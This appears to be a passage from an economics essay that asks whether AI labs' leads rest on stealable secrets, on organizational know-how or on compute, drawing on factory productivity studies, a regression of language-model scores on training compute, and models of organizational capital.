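# Organizational Capital and Persistent Productivity Gaps Between Firms as a Model of AI Lab Leads

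## What an AI lab's lead is, and two accounts of what it rests on

Organizational capital is the productive know-how that an organization builds up over time in its practices, relationships and shared experience. Economists use the idea to explain why firms that make the same product from the same inputs differ widely in how much they produce, and why the differences last for years although rivals try to copy the best firms. Some of the companies that train the most capable AI models also lead others. Their leads may rest on organizational capital, like that of a well-run factory, or on a few pieces of information that a thief or a departing employee could take. Which explanation is right bears on whether one group or several will control the most powerful AI.

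### What a frontier lab makes

A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are the leading examples, and Chinese firms such as DeepSeek and Moonshot are some months behind. The main product is a large language model, a program that takes in text and produces text, computer code or actions on a computer. A model is a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, and training sets their values. In the first stage, a cluster of specialized chips processes trillions of tokens (words and pieces of words) and adjusts the weights so that the model predicts the next token better. Engineers then tune the model on worked examples, human ratings and problems with checkable answers. The finished weights are stored in a file, and anyone with the file and enough chips can run the model. Developers of "open-weight"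 models publish the file, while the frontier labs mostly keep theirs private and sell access.

Training a model takes compute, data, algorithms and staff. Compute is the number of calculations used in training, and it requires chips and electricity. Data is the text and exercises the model learns from. Algorithms are the methods, from the model's internal design to how the data is mixed. Staff make choices about the other three and keep the cluster running. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described the field's basic finding in a March 2025 interview at the Council on Foreign Relations, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*. With more computation and data, he said, even relatively simple algorithms produce models that improve at cognitive tasks across the board. If this fully explained a lab's lead, a newcomer with enough money could become one of the leading labs.

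### Leads in months and in compute

A lead is usually measured in months, by how long ago the leader released a model as good as the follower's best. The hard part is deciding when two models are equally good. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, uses a method from educational testing. Each model i gets a capability θᵢ and each test question j a difficulty δⱼ. The model's chance of success is σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability. A model whose capability equals a question's difficulty succeeds half the time. CAISI fitted these numbers to the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, which put all the models on one scale, and used release dates to convert gaps on that scale into months. By this method, DeepSeek V4 Pro, the strongest Chinese model CAISI had evaluated as of April 2026, performed about as well as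 OpenAI's GPT-5, which was then eight months old. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to report, the same model looked only two months behind.

The choice of tests can lengthen or shorten the measured gap by half a year, and the method of calculation also matters. Epoch AI, a research institute that merges many benchmarks into one index, found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones since January by an average of four months, or 8 points. It also found that the frontier rises 14 points a year, and at that rate 8 points is nearly seven months. Both figures can be right because the frontier moves in jumps. A model that scores just above an old leader is given a short lag, however far it is behind the newest model. The gap also varies by field. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute,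 puts recent open models four to seven months behind in cyber capabilities, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025.

Leads among the top labs are even shorter. OpenAI's GPT-4 stayed at the top of the index for about a year after March 2023, and according to Epoch AI the next-longest stay, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that first place has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, with a median stay of about seven weeks. These figures cover only single released models. A lab may lose first place in March and retake it in May while holding back a better model the whole time.

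One can also measure a lead by the extra compute the follower would need to match it. Amodei told CFR that the cost of producing a given level of model intelligence falls roughly fourfold a year as methods improve. A lab whose methods are m months out of date therefore needs about 4^(m/12) times the leader's compute to get the same result, or 1.6 times for a four-month lag and 2.5 times for an eight-month lag. This second unit is more useful here because we can use it to compare better methods with more chips.

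### Secrets or know-how

On the secrets account, a lead consists of a short list of secrets that can be written down briefly and used by a competent outsider who obtains them. Examples would be a better way to schedule a training run or a formula for mixing data. The account's best-known phrase comes from Amodei, who told CFR that many algorithmic secrets are "$100 million secrets that are a few lines of code". If this is right, one theft, one published paper or one well-informed employee who changes jobs can erase a lead, and the follower catches up about as fast as it can start a new training run.

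On the know-how account, a lead is organizational capital. It consists of how hundreds of people divide up the work, their tools, their habits for deciding which experiments to believe, and their shared memory of what has failed. Rivals may therefore close the gap slowly even if they know a great deal about the leader and employ some of its former staff. Amodei has also given this view some support. In February 2025 the interviewer for ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast on China and technology, asked him how much tacit knowledge (knowledge that people use but cannot fully put into words) a rival would need to profit from stolen weights. Amodei replied that running the stolen model would not be hard, but that using it to develop the next one would be substantially harder because it was optimized for a different cluster and setup.

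Neither remark is strong evidence about what a lead rests on. The first was part of a plea for government help against espionage, and the second concerns the fit between a model and its hardware, which is narrower than know-how in general. The same person made both remarks within a few weeks, and they are compatible, because a lab can have some secrets worth stealing and also a way of working that nobody can steal. The dispute is over which of them accounts for most of the lead.

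### Subtracting compute first

A lab can also lead because it has more chips, and that advantage has to be subtracted before either account applies. It may be large. Amodei told CFR that spending on models had been growing about tenfold a year while methods improved fourfold. At those rates, a lab eight months behind in both would trail by a factor of 4.6 in spending and 2.5 in methods, so more of its lag would come from spending.

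Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, carry out the subtraction statistically on 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They estimate each model's training compute as C = 6 × N × D, with N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens; 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens make 6 × 10²⁴ calculations. They then fit

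ln(y / (1 − y)) = constant + β log C + period + developer + remainder

where y is the score on a broad knowledge and reasoning test. The period term picks up progress that the whole field shares. The developer term is what is left for the company that built the model, once compute and release date have had their share. In their data a tenfold increase in compute adds 0.79 to the left-hand side, so a developer whose models sit 0.79 above expectation has an advantage worth ten times the compute. At the frontier they attribute 80–90% of performance to compute.

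That is a warning to both accounts, though the equation doesn't fully separate compute from the developer's contribution. It covers the training of the finished model but leaves out the earlier experiments. Amodei told CFR that DeepSeek spent a few million dollars on its celebrated model but, like its US rivals, billions on the research and effort around it. A lab with more chips for experiments will find better training recipes, so its developer term will include some of the effect of compute.

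Sometimes the follower comes out ahead after adjusting for compute and time. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10²⁵ calculations to train and that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released not quite six months later, took 5.8 × 10²⁴, about an eleventh as many. Their index scores are 150.0 and 148.2. Half a year of progress at Amodei's rate would account for a factor of two, which leaves a factor of nearly six in Moonshot's favor. This doesn't prove that Moonshot is the better organization, because the GPT-5 estimate is speculative and a follower can learn from the leader's published outputs. But a lead in capability is different from a lead in efficiency, and only a lead in efficiency can be evidence of secrets or know-how.

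### The question in 2022 and 2023

In an online exchange in 2022, before ChatGPT was released, one participant suspected that the top labs were accumulating advantages that money could not quickly buy, such as know-how, organizational practices, internal tools and relationships with important outside partners. The participant asked how far these would protect the labs from a rich newcomer. A skeptic replied that Anthropic had set up the infrastructure for training large models from scratch in less than a year, and that EleutherAI, a volunteer group with hardly any money, had trained a model of about 20 billion parameters, when Google's largest, PaLM, had 540 billion.

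Both cases are weaker than they look. Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI together at the end of 2020, and Amodei had helped develop GPT-2 and GPT-3 there. Their fast start shows that a team can take its know-how to a new company, not that an outsider can manage without it. EleutherAI showed that amateurs could enter the field, but its model was far from the frontier. The skeptic also guessed that established labs would gain larger advantages as the technology grew more complicated.

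A year later, a Google employee made the skeptical case in an internal document, which Patel and Ahmad (2023) published as *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*. Fortune (2023) named the employee as Luke Sernau, a senior engineer. A "moat", in the investor Warren Buffett's usage, is whatever protects a business from competitors. "We have no secret sauce," Sernau wrote. Google's researchers were regularly leaving for other companies, so he argued that Google should assume its rivals knew everything it knew. Since the weights of Meta's LLaMA model leaked in March 2023, hobbyists had been improving it within days and for a few hundred dollars, with results that Sernau thought close to ChatGPT's. He predicted that open alternatives would eventually overtake Google and OpenAI unless the two companies changed course.

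Patel and Ahmad published the memo with a note that they disagreed, and three and a half years later its forecast has not come true. Closed models still lead. Sernau's own examples show part of the reason. The hobbyists started from a base model that Meta had paid to train, and one of the most successful projects, Vicuna, tuned it on conversations that users had copied out of ChatGPT. This is a cheap way to approach the performance of an existing model, but it helps little with building the next one. Sernau was right, however, that the gap would stay small, and the firm that published the memo now concedes much of his point. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), its analysts judge the newest open models capable of many of the coding and agent tasks on which Anthropic built its revenue.

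*The moat is moot* (Nicolas, 2026) uses this record to distinguish a single model's lead from a lab's capacity to keep producing models that are slightly ahead. Rivals match any single model within three or four months, but by then Anthropic and OpenAI have usually released another, at a median interval of eight weeks. An account of their lead therefore needs to explain that capacity. Organizational capital would explain it, but so would a larger budget for chips.

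### The argument for know-how

The case for treating lab leads as organizational capital has four premises:

1. A gap between labs remains after one counts their inputs, compute above all.
2. Most of the remainder is not a list of facts that an outsider could obtain and use.
3. The gap outlasts imitation by rivals and the movement of staff between them.
4. Whatever makes these three things true of ordinary firms is also at work in AI labs.

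Google is often cited as evidence of a gap between labs that inputs don't explain, but its trouble may be confined to coding tools, in which case it is poor evidence of a general gap in ability. According to Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch*, the company invented the key technologies behind modern AI and put massive effort into its Gemini models, yet cannot keep pace with the front-runners; in an informal survey on coding tools, fewer than one respondent in a hundred preferred Gemini. But Epoch AI scores two models from February 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, at 156.6 and 155.3, a difference well inside the margin of error.

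Even if the gap were well established, it would still be unclear what the remainder consists of. Mertens and colleagues list fine-tuning strategies, high-quality datasets, teacher models and engineering excellence as possible contents of their developer term. A thief could copy a dataset much more easily than engineering excellence. The regression cannot separate the two, so the second premise needs its own evidence.

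The persistence of a lead is also ambiguous. A lead could last because its contents are hard to copy, or because the leader replaces each leaked secret with a new one. In the second case, each secret can be copied once it leaks, as the secrets account holds, but the ability to keep finding new ones may be organizational. The two accounts are probably closest here. A successful theft would therefore refute the know-how account only if the thief then kept up with the leader.

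The premise about ordinary firms matters more than its position at the end suggests. Economists have studied factories for decades, while frontier labs are few, young and secretive, so most of the good evidence comes from other industries. There are obvious reasons to doubt that this evidence applies to AI labs. An AI model is a file that anyone with access can copy, unlike a steel mill's output, and senior staff move between leading rivals more freely in AI than in most other industries.

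### One dominant developer or several

Amodei told CFR that whoever establishes dominance in AI will have military and economic dominance everywhere. Writers on AI risk use the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead large enough for its holder to dominate all rivals. Whether any lab or state could get one depends on how large leads grow and how well they hold up against competitors. How well they hold up is the part that depends on secrets and know-how.

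If leads rest mostly on secrets, the outcome depends on security. A lab that protects its secrets well could pull far ahead, while a single breach could let several actors catch up overnight. If leads rest mostly on know-how, a breach matters less, because the thief gains one model and falls behind again when the next arrives. Such a lead can be durable without being large, and a lab that stays three months ahead for ten years may never be able to dominate anybody. If leads rest mostly on compute, the outcome depends mainly on capital and chip supply. Mertens and colleagues accordingly think it unlikely that any firm or country can sustain dominance without superior access to compute.

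Safety plans depend on the same point. Amodei told ChinaTalk that a gap of more than two years between the United States and China is not feasible, but that a country with a two-year lead might spend six months of it making its own systems safe. Such a plan assumes that the lead will outlast those six months. Under the secrets account, this requires two years without a serious leak, which Amodei called "quite challenging" when the thief is a state.

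## How large the unexplained gaps are, in factories and among AI developers

The case for treating AI labs' leads as organizational capital starts from differences in output that measured inputs don't explain. Economists have measured such gaps in manufacturing for decades using total factor productivity (TFP), which is output relative to all measured inputs combined. Mertens and colleagues have done roughly the same for language models, with compute as the only input. Both approaches find gaps, but for most frontier labs the AI estimates are too imprecise to establish the gap's size or even its direction.

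### How the residual is calculated

A factory uses capital K (buildings and machines), labor L and materials M to make output Y. Economists usually combine them with a formula named after Charles Cobb and Paul Douglas:

TFP = Y / (Kᵃ × Lᵇ × Mᶜ)

Each exponent measures how much output responds to that input. If a is 0.2, 1% more capital raises output by about 0.2%. Economists estimate the exponents by regression or derive them from each input's share of total costs.

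Suppose two brickworks each have $10 million of kilns and machinery, 100 workers and $5 million of clay and fuel. One fires 10 million bricks a year and the other 19.2 million. Their inputs are equal, so the second has 1.92 times the TFP of the first, whatever the exponents on those inputs. If the second actually had 50% more kilns and machinery, that would account for a factor of 1.5^0.2, or 1.08, and the TFP ratio would fall to 1.77.

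TFP is therefore a residual, the part of output that the listed inputs don't explain. *What Determines Productivity?* (Syverson, 2010) calls it "in some ways a measure of our ignorance". Good management would raise the second brickworks' residual, but so would a secret schedule for firing the kiln, better clay or a mistake in the accounts.

### The spread among factories

Syverson compared the plants at the 90th and 10th percentiles of total factor productivity (TFP) within each narrowly defined US manufacturing industry. In the average industry, the more productive plant made 1.92 times as much from the same measured inputs. In an industry where this ratio is one standard deviation above the average, it is about 2.3.

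Poorer countries seem to have wider gaps. Syverson cites work by Chang-Tai Hsieh and Peter Klenow, who found ratios of about 5 to 1 in China and India. Part of the contrast with 1.92 comes from their method, which gives 3.3 for the United States. Even comparisons that use the same method are doubtful, because the US Census Bureau edits factories' returns and fills in missing answers. Rotemberg and White (2021), in *Plant-to-Table(s and Figures)*, examined the original US returns and found substantially more dispersion in inputs, output and productivity than in the cleaned version that most researchers use. They also found that allocative efficiency, a measure of how well an industry's inputs are distributed among its plants, was about five times higher in the cleaned data for 2002 and 2007, and 50 times higher for 2012, even after they dropped extreme values. Some of the extra dispersion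 must come from typing errors and misread questions. But if one country cleans its data heavily and another does not, part of the measured difference between their factories comes from the cleaning.

Within the United States, where the method has stayed much the same, the gaps have not closed. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *A Joint Project* compares plants at the 75th and 25th percentiles of productivity in 86 manufacturing industries. In the average industry, the plant at the 75th percentile was 1.59 times as productive as the other in 1987 and 1.70 times as productive in 2021. With more weight on larger plants, the ratio rises only from 1.58 to 1.63.

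The spread can stay stable even if the plants at the top change. To measure how long plants keep their advantages, economists regress the logarithm of a plant's TFP on its value a year earlier. Syverson reports coefficients of 0.6 to 0.8 from studies including one he wrote with Lucia Foster and John Haltiwanger. A coefficient of 0.8 means that a plant keeps, on average, 80% of its log advantage into the next year. At that rate, a plant that began 1.92 times as productive as another would be 1.24 times as productive after five years. At 0.6, it would be only 1.05 times as productive. These advantages fade faster than the phrase "persistent differences" suggests, but the projection probably overstates the decay, because random errors in the yearly figures lower the coefficient and a plant with a permanent advantage falls back toward its own high average instead of the industry's.

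### How much of the factory gap is real

Most plants report revenue rather than physical output, and this can distort TFP in either direction. A brickworks with no competitor nearby can charge 20% more for the same bricks and will look 20% more productive. Efficient plants, however, tend to charge lower prices, so their revenue understates how much they make. Syverson notes that the productivity gaps are even wider in studies that count physical output. Prices can therefore make the wrong plant look most productive without exaggerating the overall spread.

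Quality is harder to deal with. If a better brick sells for more, a plant's revenue partly reflects the higher quality, unlike its brick count. Official industry categories can also be broader than their names suggest. The Bureau of Labor Statistics puts ice, bottled water and spirits in one beverage industry, where the ratio of productivity at the 75th percentile to productivity at the 25th reached 3.3 in 2000. The ratio for truck bodies and trailers has stayed between about 1.2 and 1.5.

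Mismeasured inputs are the most serious problem with reading the residual as know-how. Statisticians may count workers without regard to skill, and they often take the value of capital from the company's books, which can list an old kiln and a new one at the same value. Any extra output from better workers or a newer kiln then shows up as productivity.

The best way to test whether the gaps are only measurement error is to compare plants that are very similar. *What Do Managers Do?* (Gibbons and Henderson, 2012) describes a study of 41 operating units in one American company's food division. The units used essentially the same technology to make nearly identical products for similar customers, yet the best was three times as productive as the worst. It was still twice as productive after the researchers adjusted for local labor markets, market size, unionization, the age of the equipment,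 product quality and local monopoly power. This ratio compares the two extremes, so it isn't comparable to Syverson's 1.92, but a gap this large between such similar units is unlikely to be only measurement error.

The premise holds for factories, but a real gap need not consist of organizational capital. In a survey of 32,000 US plants, *What Drives Differences in Management?* (Brynjolfsson, Foster and colleagues, 2017) found that management practices account for about a fifth of the productivity spread, about as much as research and development. Averages from manufacturing also may not apply to a handful of leading companies. Gibbons and Henderson cite a study by Gabriel Hawawini and colleagues in which much of the lasting difference in performance between firms came from the extremes. Dropping the two best and two worst firms in each industry reduced the part of performance tied to the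 individual firm by 35–54%. The leading AI labs are the extreme cases in their industry, so the gaps between them could be larger than those between ordinary firms.

### The same calculation for language models

The regression that Mertens and colleagues fit to their 809 models has the same form as the factory formula, which in logarithms is:

ln Y = a ln K + b ln L + c ln M + plant's TFP

For a language model, ln Y is replaced by the log-odds of a correct answer (the logarithm of the odds), which suit a score that can't go above 100%. The scores come from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, and are corrected for lucky guesses. Compute replaces capital, labor and materials. The developer term is the company's TFP relative to a group of small developers. Prices don't distort this measure because the output is a test score, but it excludes any ability the test doesn't cover, such as writing software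 over many hours.

Mertens and colleagues divide the credit using the Shapley method from game theory, because the explanations overlap. Large companies use more compute, for example, so a high score could be credited to the company or to its compute. The method adds the explanations to the regression in every possible order and credits each one with its average improvement to the fit.

Across all 809 models, compute explains 32% of the variation in scores, the company about 18% and the release period about 3%. The remaining 47% is specific to the individual model. Among the 122 models from ten major developers, compute explains 45%, the company 14% and the release period about 5%, which leaves 36% unexplained. When Mertens and colleagues split these 122 models into halves by compute, the unexplained share was 39% for the larger models and 32% for the smaller ones.

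They give the company share as 14–18% in one place and 14–34% in another. They don't explain the difference, but the narrow range fits the two undivided samples and the wide one seems to include the halves. The share should be higher in the halves because models of similar size differ less in compute, so compute explains less of the difference between their scores and the company can explain more. How much the developer matters therefore depends on which models are compared. Compute will look decisive in a sample that runs from hobbyists' models to GPT-4.5, but other factors will matter more among close rivals.

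### Developer effects as compute

The table converts the effect of each of the ten major developers into the factor by which a small developer would have to multiply its compute to get the same score. The conversion divides the effect by 0.79, the gain in log-odds from ten times the compute, and raises ten to the power of the result. DeepSeek's effect of 0.28 becomes a factor of 2.3, and Microsoft's 1.41 becomes 60.5. The published standard errors are converted in the same way. Qwen is a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, 01.AI is a Chinese startup, and xAI is Elon Musk's AI company.

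| Developer | Compute factor | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 61 | 41–92 |
| Microsoft | 60.5 | 37–99 |
| 01.AI | 23 | 9–57 |
| xAI | 13 | 0.2–950 |
| OpenAI | 10 | 0.2–550 |
| Anthropic | 9 | 0.2–380 |
| Qwen | 7 | 2–22 |
| Google | 6 | 2–19 |
| Meta | 5 | 1–23 |
| DeepSeek | 2.3 | 0.6–8 |

For example, a model that gets 40% of the questions right has odds of 0.4/0.6, whose logarithm is −0.41. A factor of 2.3 adds 0.79 × log₁₀ 2.3, or 0.29, which brings the total to −0.12 and the score to about 47%. With Microsoft's factor of 60.5, the score would be 73%. These factors look so much larger than the 1.92 for factories partly because they measure how much more *input* would give the same output, and extra compute brings steeply diminishing returns. Doubling the compute raises the same model's score only from 40% to 46%.

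The estimates for OpenAI and Anthropic are so uncertain that their models could be anywhere from five times less efficient than a small developer's to several hundred times more efficient. This is probably because the data include only very large models from these labs, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the company from the effect of size. The slope of 0.79 has a standard error of 0.19. Over a thousandfold difference in compute, this alone produces an error of almost 0.6 in log-odds, while OpenAI's estimated effect is only 0.8. Google, which also released small models, is the only one of today's three leading labs whose effect is clearly above zero. Even the narrow ranges in the table should probably be wider, because the usual way of calculating them works badly for an effect that belongs to a single developer.

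The top of the table is better evidence about small models than about leading labs. Nvidia and Microsoft are far ahead of Meta, Google and DeepSeek in the half of the sample with less compute, but in the half with more compute, Microsoft is in the middle and Nvidia is last by a wide margin. If Nvidia were simply better at building models, it should not go from first to last as the models get bigger.

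Nvidia's Minitron 4B may illustrate what is happening. It is the smallest model from a major developer to reach 15% on the test, and Mertens and colleagues put its compute at 10^21.4 calculations, a fiftieth of what the first major developer's model to reach that score needed. But Nvidia made it by cutting down a larger model and retraining it on the larger model's outputs, and 10^21.4 is far too little to include the larger model's training. Similarly, a brickworks that gets its bricks half made from a sister plant will look very productive if the sister plant's work isn't counted.

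The comparison group has a similar problem. Many entries in the data are tuned versions of existing models, and 770 of them derive from 211 base models. Mertens and colleagues give each tuned version the compute of its base model. A hobbyist who spends a few hundred dollars tuning Meta's model is therefore credited with Meta's compute, and the resulting model reflects much of Meta's skill. The regression estimate that DeepSeek is 2.3 times as efficient as small developers is thus partly a comparison with other large companies' work.

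### Differences within one company

The spread between models from the same developer is also large. After adjustment for compute and release period, a model at the 90th percentile is 41 times as compute-efficient as one at the 10th, and on a mathematics benchmark the ratio is 186. So two models from one company can differ by nearly as much as the average models of Microsoft and a small developer.

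The evidence from factories gives no reason to expect organizational capital to improve everything a company makes by the same amount, so the spread between one company's models doesn't count against the know-how account. The 41 food units had the same owner and technology, yet the best made twice as much as the worst. Some of the spread between models is also deliberate, since a company may tune one model for programming or build a cheap one for customers who don't need a model that scores well on a knowledge test.

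The remainder may also include some know-how. The regression estimates only one effect per company for the whole period from October 2022 to March 2025, which captures a steady advantage but misses much of one that grew over that time. If a lab improved quickly, its early models would fall below its own average and its later ones above it, and the regression would count the improvement as a difference between individual models.

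### What the 80–90% refers to

Mertens and colleagues attribute 80–90% of frontier performance to compute. This is a share of the best model's performance in each of two periods, not a share of one lab's lead over another. It was 77% for Meta's Llama 2 70B in 2023 and 88% for OpenAI's GPT-4.5 in early 2025.

From Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5, the score rose from 30.2% to 84.6%, or by 2.5 in log-odds. Estimated compute grew about 5,000-fold, from 10^23.9 to 10^27.6 calculations, which by itself adds 2.9, more than the whole rise. Progress shared by the whole field adds 0.7, and the difference between OpenAI's and Meta's company effects adds 0.3. GPT-4.5 was inefficient by OpenAI's own standards, which subtracts 1.3.

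This is good evidence about why the frontier moved, but much weaker evidence about why one lab leads another at a given moment, because rivals' budgets don't differ 5,000-fold. If one lab uses twice as much compute as another, the regression predicts a difference of only 0.24. The estimated difference between OpenAI's and DeepSeek's company effects is 0.52, equivalent to using 4.6 times as much compute. That estimate is very uncertain, but it illustrates how compute can explain nearly all progress over two years and less than half of a lead.

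The contribution of compute also depends partly on a weak outside estimate of GPT-4.5's compute, which OpenAI has not published. The estimate, 10^27.6, is 60 times Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-5, a later model. If the GPT-4.5 figure is ten times too high, compute contributes 2.1 instead of 2.9, and GPT-4.5 looks less wasteful. When Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without such estimates, the best remaining model was DeepSeek V3, and compute still accounted for 1.5 of its improvement of about 1.8 over Llama 2 70B.

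The other is the slope, which is flatter for the larger models of major developers: ten times the compute adds 0.47 rather than 0.79. If that flatter slope held all the way from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5, compute would explain 1.7 of the 2.5, or about 70%. Compute would still be the largest cause, but methods and organization could account for much more. With a flatter slope, a rival would also need more extra compute to match any given efficiency advantage. DeepSeek's effect of 0.28 is equivalent to 2.3 times the compute at the steeper slope and about four times at the flatter one.

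### Whether compute and skill can be separated

The regression treats better methods as a fixed multiplier on compute, so a method that doubles the efficiency of a small training run should also double that of a huge one. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) gives reason to doubt this. It finds that a decade of better algorithms may have made small runs of about 10^16 calculations only 20 times more efficient, whereas an earlier estimate put the decade's gain at 22,000-fold. The paper attributes 72% of the gain at 2023 levels of compute, measured in logarithms, to the switch from an older design called the LSTM to the transformer, which today's language models use. Most of the rest comes from a better balance between model size and the amount of data.

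Both of those ideas can be described in a research paper, so at least some of the largest gains have come from knowledge that a competent outsider could use. If such ideas are worth more to a lab with more compute, its success can't be cleanly divided between ideas and compute. Mertens and colleagues tested whether the benefit of additional compute rose over time, but their estimates, though positive, were too uncertain to distinguish from zero. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which also measures gains in compute efficiency, raises the same possibility but reports having too little data to test it in detail. Its estimates exclude distilled models, which are trained on another model's outputs, and so avoid the kind of problem that Minitron creates.

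Estimates of the progress shared by all developers agree more closely. Mertens and colleagues find that it multiplied effective compute by 7.5 between their first and last periods, or by about 3.5 a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a February 2026 post, collects three other estimates, which work out to a factor of about three to four a year. The agreement is partly luck, because in Mertens and colleagues' regression the whole gain comes between the first and middle periods, with no further gain by the last. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates a factor of five a year with one family of models as its reference and four with another, and the margins of error run from one or two up to ten. If the progress of the whole field can't be estimated more precisely than that, we shouldn't expect much precision about a single company.

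Labs also choose how much compute to buy, and the choice depends partly on how good they are. Economists long ago found the same problem in factory data. Syverson explains that efficient producers tend to use more inputs, so a regression can overstate the effect of the inputs by including some of the producers' efficiency in it. Likewise, a lab with good models can raise more money and buy more chips, and some of its skill will then be counted as an effect of compute.

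Leaving experiments out of the regression biases it in the opposite direction, because their results are counted as the company's own efficiency. The omission may be large, since Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* calls research costs the main reason that AI companies aren't yet profitable. The same results also count as efficiency for a follower that learns of the methods without paying for the research. Nobody knows whether the bias from omitting experiments is larger than the bias from labs' choice of compute, so the direction of the overall error is unclear.

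The data also stop in March 2025 and leave out reasoning models, which use extra compute to work through a problem before they answer. Mertens and colleagues excluded ten of these models, including OpenAI's o1, because the compute used in answering was unknown. With the ten included, compute was still the main cause of progress at the frontier, but by a smaller margin. All the leading labs now sell reasoning models, so the 80–90% figure applies to an earlier generation.

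### What remains after compute

Some difference in efficiency between developers probably remains after accounting for compute. It is clearest for small models and for companies not currently at the frontier. For OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, nobody has yet shown an efficiency gap with anything like the rigor of the study of the 41 food units. Even a precise estimate would not show whether the gap came from secrets or from know-how.

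## What organizational capital is and how it differs from a secret

Economists disagree about whether organizational capital lies in what managers know about their staff, in the firm's routines, in the plant itself or in what key employees know. For an AI lab, the answer affects what a thief could take and what the lab loses when people leave.

### Where the know-how sits

Prescott and Visscher's *Organization Capital* (1980) defines the capital as information about employees, including which workers suit which tasks, which of them work well together and what skills they have learned on the job. QuantEcon's online lecture *Organization Capital* sets out their model. A firm doesn't know a recruit's aptitude at first, so it puts each one in a trial job, observes a noisy signal of aptitude every period and later assigns them to one of two permanent jobs. A firm that grows quickly has to fill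 its permanent jobs sooner, so it learns less about each person. In the lecture's example, a tenth of the staff quits each period and half the jobs are trial jobs. A firm that isn't growing can watch each recruit for 5.6 periods and puts about 13% of them in the wrong job. A firm growing 30% a period can watch each recruit for only 0.9 periods and puts about 26% in the wrong job.

Much of this information is useless elsewhere. An employee who knows whom to ask when a problem comes up has to learn that again at the next firm, and what managers know about a team loses its value if the team breaks up.

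Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter's *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982) locates a firm's know-how in its routines, the ways of doing things that it repeats without working them out again. A routine can outlive everyone who started it, because new staff learn it by working alongside others. The firm retains it through use, often without a written description. A lab's weekly meeting about which experiments to continue could be such a routine, even if nobody who attends could explain why it works.

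Atkeson and Kehoe (2002), in *Measuring Organization Capital*, treat organizational capital as knowledge held in a plant, which is lost for good if the plant closes. A new plant starts with the best available blueprints but little experience of using them, and its productivity then grows at a rate that depends on its age. They use plants' growth to infer how much plants learn. A group of new American factories increases its share of manufacturing employment about sevenfold by the time it is 20 years old. In the model, a plant's size is proportional to its own productivity, so this growth implies that plants learn a lot and keep learning for two decades. The inference depends on that assumption, since a plant could also grow because customers come to trust it.

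Eisfeldt and Papanikolaou, in *Organization Capital and the Cross-Section of Expected Returns* (2013), locate organizational capital in "key talent", the managers and technical staff that a firm can't do without. Their productivity depends partly on the firm they work for, but they can leave and take some of the accumulated knowledge with them, so the owners have to share the returns with them. When new firms become more attractive, key staff can demand more pay or leave. This makes a firm that relies on organizational capital riskier for its shareholders than one whose capital is mostly machines.

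Suppose a group of senior researchers leaves a lab together to found a rival. In Eisfeldt and Papanikolaou's model, the old lab loses the organizational capital that the group takes to the new one. In Atkeson and Kehoe's model, that capital stays with the old lab, and the founders start with good blueprints but no experience. For Nelson and Winter, the old lab's routines survive if enough people who practice them remain. In Prescott and Visscher's account, each lab ends up with part of the capital, because the founders keep their knowledge of how to work with one another and the old lab keeps what it knows about everyone else.

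Anthropic's founders did roughly this when they left OpenAI in 2020, and both companies have been at the frontier since. That is hard to reconcile with any model in which only one firm can have the knowledge. Eisfeldt and Papanikolaou say they assume, for simplicity, that the old firm loses everything. In practice, two firms can have the same know-how if enough of the people who have it stay behind.

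### Measuring it with accounting data

Organizational capital is a kind of intangible capital, as are software, patents, brands and the results of research. When a firm sells a patent or licenses its software, the price gives outsiders some idea of what the asset is worth. Economists have to estimate the value of a firm's routines indirectly, because the firm can't sell them separately from itself.

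One way is to add up what the firm has spent. Eisfeldt and Papanikolaou use selling, general and administrative expenses (SG&A), an accounting category that covers white-collar wages, training, consulting and information technology, among much else. They turn this spending into a stock with the perpetual-inventory method, which statisticians also use for research and development:

Oₜ = (1 − δ) × Oₜ₋₁ + Sₜ / Pₜ

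Here O is the stock of organizational capital, S is the year's SG&A spending, P is the consumer price index and δ is the share of the old stock that wears out each year, which they set at 15%. For the starting value they use O₀ = S₁ / (g + δ), where g is the average growth rate of SG&A spending, 10% a year in their data.

If a firm spends $100 million in its first year and $110 million in its second, with no inflation, its starting stock is 100 / (0.10 + 0.15), or $400 million. The stock is 0.85 × 400 + 100, or $440 million, after the first year and 0.85 × 440 + 110, or $484 million, after the second. If all the firm's experienced staff then resigned, the formula would still give $484 million.

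The method measures spending, whether or not anyone learned from it. A failed reorganization and the rent on the head office both add to the stock, but a good habit that cost nothing does not. The level also depends heavily on δ. The same firm would start with $500 million at 10% and $167 million at 50%. Eisfeldt and Papanikolaou avoid some of these problems by ranking each firm only against others in its industry, and their results hold for any δ from 10% to 50%. But a ranking doesn't show how much organizational capital a firm has. It would be especially misleading for a lab that books its researchers' pay as research and development, because a measure based on SG&A would then count the sales staff but leave out most of the people who train the models.

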